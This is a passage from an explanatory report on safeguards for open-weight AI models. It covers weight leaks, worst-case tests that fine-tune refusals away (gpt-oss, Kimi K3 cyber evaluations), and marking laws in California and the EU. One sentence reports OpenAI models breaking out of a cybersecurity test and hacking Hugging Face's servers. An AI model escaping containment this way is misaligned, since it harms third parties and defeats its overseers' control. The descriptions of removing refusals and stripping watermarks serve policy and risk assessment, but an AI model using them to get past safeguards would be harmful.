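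The more immediate obstacle is the computing time and storage that obfuscation requires. Refael and colleagues cite an estimate for a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, and the obfuscated version would occupy 11.6 gigabytes and take 77 seconds per run. By comparison, a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token.

A released filter would be weaker than a hosted one even if it were perfectly obfuscated, because users could try to trick their own copies as many times as they liked.

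### What users lose

Researchers lose the ability to examine and change the whole model. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, enabled independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced ones. A developer can partly meet this objection by giving selected researchers a key or a licensed copy, but the developer then chooses who may investigate its product and may not give critics priority.

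Privacy is a problem mainly for hosted models. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes a dilemma in which users of a hosted model have to share private data with its developer, while users who have the weights can use the model for purposes the developer prohibits. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) notes that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs restricted the use of hosted models, and proposes confidential inference, which keeps requests hidden from both the provider and the cloud company.

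Protected chips can help keep users' requests private from the provider, and a filter can run inside the protected area too. But if the provider cannot read the requests, its staff cannot do the monitoring that makes hosted filters hard to defeat, such as reviewing suspicious conversations and noticing new kinds of attack. The developer could let the filter report some requests, though users would have to trust that it reports only those.

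Withholding models also gives their developers more power. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. If the best models were available only through a few companies, the people working on these projects would depend on those companies' prices, rules and willingness to keep serving them.

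Özcan and colleagues answer that developers should withhold an advanced model's weights until there is credible evidence of effective ways to reduce the risks. They want policymakers to treat advanced models separately from other AI systems, so the rule need not affect less capable ones. But they acknowledge that there is no common standard for judging the evidence, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

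A single developer's restraint may only delay the spread of an ability. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the task. Such a delay can be valuable if others use it to prepare, for example by fixing security holes that someone could find with the next open model. Keeping the ability out of circulation would require developers of comparable models to withhold them too.

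### When weights leak

All these arrangements fail if the complete, readable weights leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases, people with legitimate access leaked the weights.

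The risk therefore grows with the number of copies. If each of n customers has an independent probability p of leaking the weights in a year, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each customer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten customers and 63% with 100. A developer that gives each customer a differently watermarked copy may be able to identify who leaked the weights, but it cannot recall them.

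Weights on a rented server are also exposed to the people who run it. *LLMs in Cloud* warns that a rogue administrator with full privileges could read a model's weights from the computer's memory. Protected chips are meant to prevent this. Doing so is easier in the cloud than on a customer's premises, because the cloud company has a reputation to lose and the developer can choose another provider.

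A developer that withholds its weights still has reason to filter the training data and train the model to refuse, because these are the only safeguards that remain if the weights leak. A gap in the model's knowledge is likely to last longer than a trained refusal.

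## How should a model be tested and released if its controls can be removed?

A provider that keeps the weights can test its model with the filters and refusals in place, because its users will get that system. A developer who publishes the weights also needs to know what the most dangerous version someone could make from them can do, and how much that version would add to what people can already get elsewhere.

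### Added risk and total risk

According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts had reached a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by "marginal" risk. This means the amount by which a release would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as hosted models or other technologies. For a single dangerous ability, one can write

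added capability = max(0, C − B),

where C is the most that anyone could get out of the new model by modifying it, and B is the most they could get from anything already available.

B is easy to get wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best hosted model would score 80 on a test of dangerous ability without its safeguards, but the safeguards limit attackers to 30. The best existing open-weight model scores 50 after modification, and a new one scores 65. B should be 50, the highest score attackers can already reach, so the release adds 15 points. A developer who sets B at 80 would conclude that the release adds nothing, but that comparison assumes the hosted model's safeguards don't work.

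Small additions can also accumulate, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If the rule allows each release to add up to 5 points, ten releases in a row could add 50 points without anyone breaking it. Developers therefore need to limit the total capability they release as well as the amount each model adds.

The value of C depends on the attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, so a test that simulates only ordinary users will underestimate what they will eventually have.

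### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, suitable training data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

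The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Rewarding compliance reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises in which the model must find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. They did not release either version.

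The comparison models were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's hosted model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted version. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

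| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
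| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

The modified model beat the human experts' score on the long answers but not on debugging protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The hacking version did only slightly better on professional-level exercises, a gain that could be due to chance, and still scored below o3. In larger simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on hacking did little to fix. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching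 published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same malicious training. For a release decision, this errs on the side of caution. But the team may also have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss, because its training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and it did not try adding back the documents that had been filtered out. Someone with better tools may later get more out of the same weights. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although it took advice from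 SecureBio and other outside groups.

For gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI had removed some hazardous material with an existing filter and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Once the team had trained away o4-mini's refusals too, the two models did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues write that filtering brought no easy gains, but add that attackers may not gain much by training the model on more biology texts either.

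This is weak evidence against filtering in general. A model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain, whereas Deep Ignorance removed every document its strictest filter flagged. The two OpenAI models may also differ in other ways that affect their biology scores.

### The safety gap grows with model size

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the difference between a model with safeguards and one with them removed depends on the model's size, which a single worst-case study can't show. It measured the difference in ten models: five from Meta's Llama 3 family (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion). The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published their software so that developers can test other models.

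They could not ask real questions about weapons and grade the answers, because no suitable public test exists and publishing one would be dangerous. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

E = compliance × accuracy.

Compliance is the share of 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model agrees to answer, scored separately for each subject. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the WMDP multiple-choice test, whose biology part Deep Ignorance also used. The program records which option the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would refuse. The safety gap is E after someone removes the safeguards minus E before.

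The Llama models' accuracy on biology rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% before removal and as high as 95% afterwards. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the 1-billion and 405-billion models, the gap would be 0.50 for the smaller one and 0.77 for the larger one.

The formula makes small models look more dangerous than they are, because guessing alone scores 25%. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the smaller model's 55% becomes 40% and the larger model's 85% becomes 80%. The larger model's gap is then 0.72, twice the smaller model's 0.36.

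Most of the Llama models had a value of E below 0.05 with their safeguards in place, whatever their size. A developer who tested only these versions would conclude that a 405-billion-parameter model was about as safe as one with 1 billion. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training. Multiple-choice questions also measure knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through a difficult task. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in large models. A removal method that required no training caused almost no loss.

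A large safety gap shows that a developer's safeguards are suppressing a dangerous ability. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a model has no gap if it either lacks the ability or has it and never refuses. For a release decision, E after the safeguards are removed matters more than the gap.

### Few developers publish such tests

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with a fine-tuning attack before release. They examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language model families from January to October 2025, and of several image and video generators often used for deepfakes. Only the gpt-oss documentation described any test that involved tampering with the model. They caution that other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

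A later review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after examining 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the review's proposed criteria for evaluating open-weight models, and most met none. Casper also co-authored this review, so the two are not fully independent. Both also end before the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two of the most capable Chinese open-weight models of 2026, so they don't show whether gpt-oss is still the only example.

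Governments tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Its developer, Moonshot AI, launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which in June was the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 didn't gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20.

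The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this is evidence of a threat to small and poorly protected organisations, not to well-defended ones.

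Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Refusals therefore did not hide its hacking ability as they hide the Llama models' biology knowledge, and removing them would add little. But the published results are for the model without further training to make it better at hacking, so they give only a lower bound on C. Such training achieved little with gpt-oss, but Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its size also limits who can modify or run it. Even at 4 bits per weight, the weights alone would take 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

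### From a test result to a release decision

Tse works at Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation concerned with AI safety, and several of his co-authors work at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. Tse and colleagues regard a worst-case test with malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. They propose to sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is acceptable even for copies that someone has stripped or maliciously fine-tuned.
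- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or widens it in stages while evaluating whether to release the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

They don't give a formula for the boundaries. The developer has to weigh the model's abilities, its potential users and their setting against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable to release in one year but not in another. This is realistic, but it leaves much of the judgment to a developer with a commercial interest in releasing the model.

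Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how an open-weight model compares with the best hosted models. They want the most intensive tests and an outside audit for models that surpass the hosted ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simpler tests for those well below. Small developers would then not have to pay for a million-dollar study of a model that adds nothing new.

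They cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a yellow-zone release. The company first let selected security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But a safety evaluation does not necessarily include an attack on the safeguards, so the order of these steps provides little evidence about the worst case.

### The dispute of July 2026

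Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American ones. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Another 52 soon signed, including Google and OpenAI, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight*. *Cui Bono* puts the number at more than 270 within two weeks.

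The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their best argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. If advanced AI is available only through a few companies, those companies' mistakes and restrictions affect everyone who depends on them.

An incident that same month supports this. OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face's servers. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face tried to use a hosted model in its response, but the provider's safeguards blocked the attempt, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The case shows that strict hosted filters can obstruct defenders in an emergency. It doesn't show that everyone needs the weights, because a provider could give verified defenders a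 less restricted hosted model. But defenders would have to obtain that access before an attack and would still depend on the provider.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but only for sufficiently capable models, whether open or hosted. Alignment means whether a model reliably acts as its developers intend.

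Amodei's strongest argument is about biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. In that case, attackers would have an advantage even if defenders had the same model. He presents this as an unproven concern that tests should examine.

Both camps have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors that people need to run their own models, while Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. *Cui Bono* points out that Amodei's proposals fit his company's position. Opinions also differ within companies. LeMagIT reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI's Dean Ball called open-weight models "ungovernable" once released, though he did not favour an explicit ban.

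The two positions are closer than the public argument suggested, since the signatories support rigorous evaluation and Amodei opposes a ban. They disagree mainly about who must prove what, and when. In their letter, the signatories call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants developers to test for harm before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but nobody can recall published weights. This favours testing the most capable models before release, though it does not justify assuming that they will fail.

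### What evidence would settle it

Worst-case tests of more models would help if the testers attack the comparison models equally hard. They would also have to measure what attackers can get from hosted models with the safeguards on. The more often attackers can trick the best hosted models into giving full answers, the less risk an equally capable open-weight model adds.

Test scores alone can't show whether a model helps a person do harm. Researchers could randomly give novices an open-weight model with its controls removed, a hosted model with safeguards, or only a search engine, then compare how well they complete a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for a harmful one. A clear advantage for the first group would support restrictions on such models, and no advantage would support the letter. Similar trials with security teams could measure how much open weights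 help defenders.

The third kind of evidence concerns time. Let L be the delay between the first hosted model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight one, and D the time defenders need to prepare. If hosted safeguards hold until then, society is exposed for

max(0, D − L).

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an idea of L for hacking. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February, so L was about four months. Defenders who need two months to find and fix the relevant flaws would be ready in time, but only if they have access to the hosted model and use it. If a defence against a new virus takes three years and L is also four months, the exposure lasts 32 months. Both values of D are invented, and L may differ in biology, but the calculation shows why a release policy that works for hacking may not work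 for biological weapons.

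## What can licences and laws require?

A developer can use a licence to forbid people from removing a safeguard, even if it cannot prevent them from doing so. Governments can punish the removal, the harm that follows, or the release of a model with too little protection. But someone has to notice a breach and find the person responsible, and both are difficult when people run copies of the model privately.

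### What licences forbid

Most open-weight models come with a licence that sets out what people may do with the files. Some licences forbid tampering with safeguards. Meta's use policy for its recent Llama models prohibits deliberately circumventing or removing safety measures, and Google's policy for Gemma 3 prohibits attempts to get around safety filters. The original Stable Diffusion licence listed forbidden uses, such as exploiting minors, and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same restrictions, but it did not forbid switching off the safety checker.

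Many other developers use general software licences. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let people change a model and use it for any purpose.

Normally only the developer can enforce a licence, because it is an agreement between the developer and the user. If a boy uses an unfiltered version of a Meta model to make a sexual image of a classmate, she has no claim against him for breaking Meta's terms, though she may have one under other laws. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to find him, show that he had accepted the terms, and persuade a court that the breach deserves a remedy. Someone who got the file from another user may never have accepted any terms. Copyright binds even people who never accepted the licence, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since an automated process sets their values.

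The Stable Diffusion licence reserved the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no technical means of doing this on a computer it does not control.

Licences have done little to deter individuals. Thousands of the altered models on Hugging Face derive from Western models, mainly Llama. Some derive from older versions with different terms, but given how many there are, few uploaders seem to fear a lawsuit. No developer appears to have won a public court case against someone for removing the safeguards from downloaded weights.

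Hosted services can enforce their terms more easily, because they have records of who connects. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its hosted AI services, and two months later it named four of the defendants.

Licences work better against businesses. A bank, for example, has an address and assets, so it can be sued, and its lawyers will probably read the terms before it installs a model. But most such companies have their own reasons to keep a filter.

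### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) makes one licence term compulsory. The state passed the act in 2024 and later postponed its start to 2 August 2026. It originally applied to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than 1 million monthly visitors or users.

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires a provider to include a hidden disclosure in every image, video or sound recording its system creates. The disclosure identifies the provider, the system and its version, and includes the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The provider must also offer a free tool that detects it. The requirements do not apply to AI-generated text, according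 to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

An open-weight developer cannot easily meet all these requirements at once. A program can write the full disclosure into each file, but a user can delete that step. A mark trained into the weights, such as Stable Signature, is harder to leave out. But it is the same in every image, so it can identify the provider and the model version but cannot record when an image was made or give it a unique identifier. The developer therefore has to add the time and the identifier in a separate step, which users can remove.

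The technical feasibility standard may excuse a developer whose marking step can be removed, but it could also count against one that relies on that step alone. Fernandez and colleagues trained a signature into an image model's decoder in about a minute, so a regulator could argue that a more durable mark was feasible.

The Act deals with copies in other hands as follows:

1. The provider requires its licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the disclosure.
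2. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it has to revoke the licence within 96 hours.
3. The licensee then has to stop using the system.

The state's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue a provider for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the model after losing its licence, these officials can seek a court order to stop it and recover their legal fees. Private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

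A 2025 amendment made it less clear who can be penalised. The original penalty applied to a "covered provider", but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies it to any "violator of this chapter", which, read literally, could include a licensee that ignores a revocation. However, the amendment counts each day as a separate violation only for providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, and it keeps the separate remedies for licensees. The law firm Morgan Lewis lists only those three groups as liable for the $5,000 penalty.

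On 30 September 2026, the governor signed a further amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), the amendment abolished the threshold of 1,000,000 users. This matters for open-weight models because nobody can count the people who use a downloaded copy. The change may also affect people who alter models, because someone who removes the mark from an image generator and publishes the result has arguably produced a generative AI system that is accessible in California, and would then have to make their own disclosure. No court has had time to decide this.

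California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June. That version shortened the deadline for dealing with a licensee to 72 hours, required action only against an "identifiable" licensee, and clarified that providers do not have to monitor or investigate their licensees. The bill may have changed again before the governor signed it, but the two cases below have much the same outcome under either deadline.

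### A named licensee and an anonymous download

Suppose a provider licenses an image model to an advertising agency, which disables the hidden disclosure and makes 1,000 images a day. After 40 days, the provider notices that the agency's images fail its detection test. The provider takes the full 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the agency then stops at once.

The rule has worked, but 44,000 unmarked images are in circulation and nobody has to recall them. The provider revoked the licence in time, so it owes no penalty on that count. The agency probably owes none either, because its duty under the Act begins only when it loses the licence, though it may have to pay damages for breaking its contract. If the Act imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day on the agency from the start, the agency would owe $220,000.

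If the provider missed the deadline by 30 days, it would owe $150,000, assuming the court counted one violation a day. Missing it by a year would cost $1.825 million, which could ruin a small developer but would be a negligible amount for one of the largest AI companies. The deadline starts only when the provider knows about the removal, so a provider that never checks its customers' images may never face one. Occasional checks with the detection tool would cost little, but the rule gives a provider no incentive to make them.

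TechNet, a technology industry association, told the committee that the June bill left model developers to police their customers. It asked for direct duties on licensees, which would close the gap in this example. But it also asked for an exemption for business-to-business uses, arguing that a provider doesn't control what its customers generate. A broad exemption could remove the agency from the Act entirely, even though the rule works best for licensees that are named businesses.

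Now suppose the provider publishes the same model and somebody downloads it anonymously. The licence requires them to keep the disclosure, but they delete it. The provider will probably never find out. Even if it comes across one of their images, the disclosure that would have shown where the image came from is gone.

Even if the provider recognises the image in some other way, it doesn't know whom to notify. Revoking an unknown person's licence doesn't stop the file from working, and the provider can't get a court order without a defendant. Revocation is also harder under Apache 2.0, which grants its rights irrevocably. The provider can therefore comply with the Act while anonymous users keep producing unmarked images. A separate duty on hosting platforms from January 2027 may make the copies of the model that produce these images harder to find.

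### Marking under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The marks must be machine-readable and, as far as technically feasible, effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

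The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from Article 50. However, the article applies to providers of AI *systems*, such as a finished app, and a file of weights is only a model. If a developer publishes the weights of an image generator and a start-up builds a web service on them, the start-up has to mark the images. Someone who runs the weights at home for private purposes has no duty to label deepfakes, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use from that requirement. An image made with a published model can therefore reach the internet without anyone having had a clear duty to mark it.

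Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, from December 2025, suggested that open-weight models have marks encoded in their weights during training. By March 2026, the second draft had softened the duties on model providers, judging by the headline of Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*.

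The final version of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) appeared on 10 June. It only "encourages" model providers to watermark at the model level, and it defines that word as a purely voluntary recommendation. Its definition of model watermarking also includes marks added while the system generates content, so a developer could follow the recommendation with a separate watermarking program that any downloader can leave out.

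Signatories have to mark most images, audio and video in at least two ways, with digitally signed metadata and with an imperceptible watermark. Metadata is information attached to the file, and the signature shows whether anyone has changed it. For plain text that can't carry metadata, a watermark is enough, and very short text needs none.

The signature depends on a secret key, which is easy to protect on the provider's server. If the program runs on a user's computer, the key may have to be there too, and the user could copy it and sign false information. The code therefore relaxes the duty to keep the key confidential where local use makes secure handling impossible.

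Signatories' terms or documentation must also prohibit the deliberate removal of metadata marks. For models and systems under open-source licences, signatories need only tell users that leaving the marks in place is good practice. The code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee compliance downstream. Signatories also promise not to supply or advertise tools made for circumventing the marks. They can keep this promise because it covers only their own products.

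Slaughter and May (2026) point out that the final version fits the law better than the first draft, since Article 50's duties apply only to systems. The technical evidence supports the change for text, because ordinary fine-tuning often removes text watermarks built into a model's weights. Requiring these watermarks would have taken developers time without providing a reliable way to identify text from modified models.

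Retreating from the requirement is harder to justify for images, because building a signature into the decoder takes few resources and barely affects picture quality. Small companies that build apps would also not each have to devise their own mark. The requirement would work best for new image models, because they have no unmarked decoder in circulation.

The code does address another weakness of watermarks, the need for a separate detector for each developer. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance through a shared detection service or a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. A newspaper could then check an image without querying every provider, as long as the watermark is still there.

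Signing the code is voluntary and doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 50, which a provider can comply with by other means. Slaughter and May think liability remains unclear if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it online. The provider may have used a robust mark, and the platform may have received a file with no detectable marks. Regulators could blame either for doing too little, but the person who stripped the marks is more clearly at fault and often harder to find.

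### Duties before release

The EU published a separate code for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaks, given how they release the model.

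This comes closer than the marking rules to requiring tamper resistance, but the code sets no minimum number of training steps or amount of attacker spending that a safeguard must withstand. On a strict reading, no current refusal training would be enough for an open-weight model with a seriously dangerous ability, since attacks succeeded against all 21 models in TamperBench. On a lenient reading, a developer could comply by using the best available defence, even if removing it costs only a few dollars.

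The reference to release strategy supports a more practical reading, in which a hosted classifier can count as a safeguard if the developer keeps the weights. A developer that publishes the weights should assume that the refusals and filters will fail, and show that the risk is still acceptable. That requires a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and perhaps filtered training data.

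This code is also voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it. A developer that does not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and has to satisfy the regulator in another way. For models in this group, that duty applies even if the developer publishes the weights.

The rules are much weaker for the person who removes a safeguard. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission proposed that someone who modifies a general-purpose model should count as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The number of calculations in a training run is roughly

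C = 6 × N × T,

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. If the original took 10²⁵, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times as much.

The Commission's computing threshold spares a hospital or university that adapts a model from a lot of paperwork. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, because a training run far below the threshold can remove a model's refusals. A better test might also consider whether someone deliberately disabled a safeguard and then published the result, so that ordinary fine-tuning would remain exempt.

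In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and to develop a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. The test will determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

For open-weight models, the test would have to use a version without refusals. A developer that expects a bad result can also avoid the voluntary review. Classified results can inform the government, but companies that need to fix their systems benefit only if officials warn them.

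### Bans on image generators made for abuse

Lawmakers can ban an image generator itself if some of its uses are harmful enough. The EU is adding a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. The ban is due to apply from 2 December 2026.

The effect of such a ban depends on whether an operator can breach it by leaving out safeguards. If prosecutors have to show that the maker intended the system for abuse, an app advertised for undressing women would be easy to prosecute. The operator of a general image service could deny that purpose, even if most requests were to undress or sexualise someone, as in the applications that AI Forensics monitored. An operator who sees such requests and still adds no filter knows enough to be held responsible.

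Making missing safeguards part of the test would cover these operators, but regulators would have to decide whether a removable filter is an adequate safeguard for a model with published weights. If they decide it is, a developer can comply by adding a filter that the most dangerous users will delete at once. If they decide it is not, the developer may have to remove sexual images from the training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and lose lawful uses as well. Even then, users can train the model on the missing content.

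A sensible rule could require different things of website operators and model developers. Website operators should have to keep a filter running, since they are able to do so. Developers have no such control over copies on other people's computers, but they can choose their training data and test how easily others could adapt the model for abuse.

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

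The word "adapted" covers people who train an ordinary model for abuse. They can commit the offence without generating an image, so the police can act on the tool itself. The offence less clearly covers someone who only switches off a general safety filter. The filter may also have blocked nude paintings and medical pictures, so its absence alone doesn't prove what the model is for. The offence also doesn't require the developer of a general model to make it hard to adapt.

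A law against generating abuse images can discourage developers from testing for one of the gravest risks of releasing an image model, because they may have to try to generate such images to find out whether the model can produce them. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting authorised testers, including AI companies and child protection organisations, run these tests under safeguards.

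### Provider, remover or misuser?

A law can place its main duty on the provider that releases a model, the person who removes a control, or the person who uses the model to cause harm. The last two may be the same person, but the user may also have downloaded a copy that someone else altered.

| Person with the duty | Example of a rule | How easy they are to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
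| Provider | Marking under Article 50 | Usually easy, though they may be abroad | Cannot control copies after release |
| Person who removes the control | UK offence of adapting an image generator for abuse | Often only a pseudonym | Many have lawful reasons |
| Person who misuses the model | Laws against sharing sexual deepfakes | Easier once they share or act on the output | Usually comes after the harm |

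A penalty deters someone who weighs the consequences only if

q × F > b,

where q is the probability of getting caught, F is the penalty and b is the benefit of breaking the rule. If removing a mark is worth $20 to someone and the fine is $5,000, the probability has to exceed 0.4%. For a person working alone on their own computer, it may well be lower. Raising the fine to $50,000 would bring the necessary probability down to 0.04%, but a fine that few people could pay would fall almost at random on the handful who get caught.

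People who misuse a model are much more likely to be caught when a victim sees the result. According to the committee's analysis of SB 1000, pupils at a California middle school circulated fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students in February 2024. A school can often trace such images to a small circle of people. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Such laws don't restrict researchers or ordinary users, because they punish the harmful act regardless of the tool used.

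The arguments for relying on punishment and compensation are less convincing for harm on a very large scale. Someone who intends to die in an attack will not fear prison, and no court can compensate thousands of victims from one person's savings. For such risks, the law has to prevent the harm, and the provider is often the only party that can affect every copy of the model before it spreads.

That does not mean a provider should pay for everything people do with its model. Such liability could end many open releases, including useful ones, and small developers could not insure against it. A negligence rule would be narrower. In a well-known 1947 decision, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

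B < P × L.

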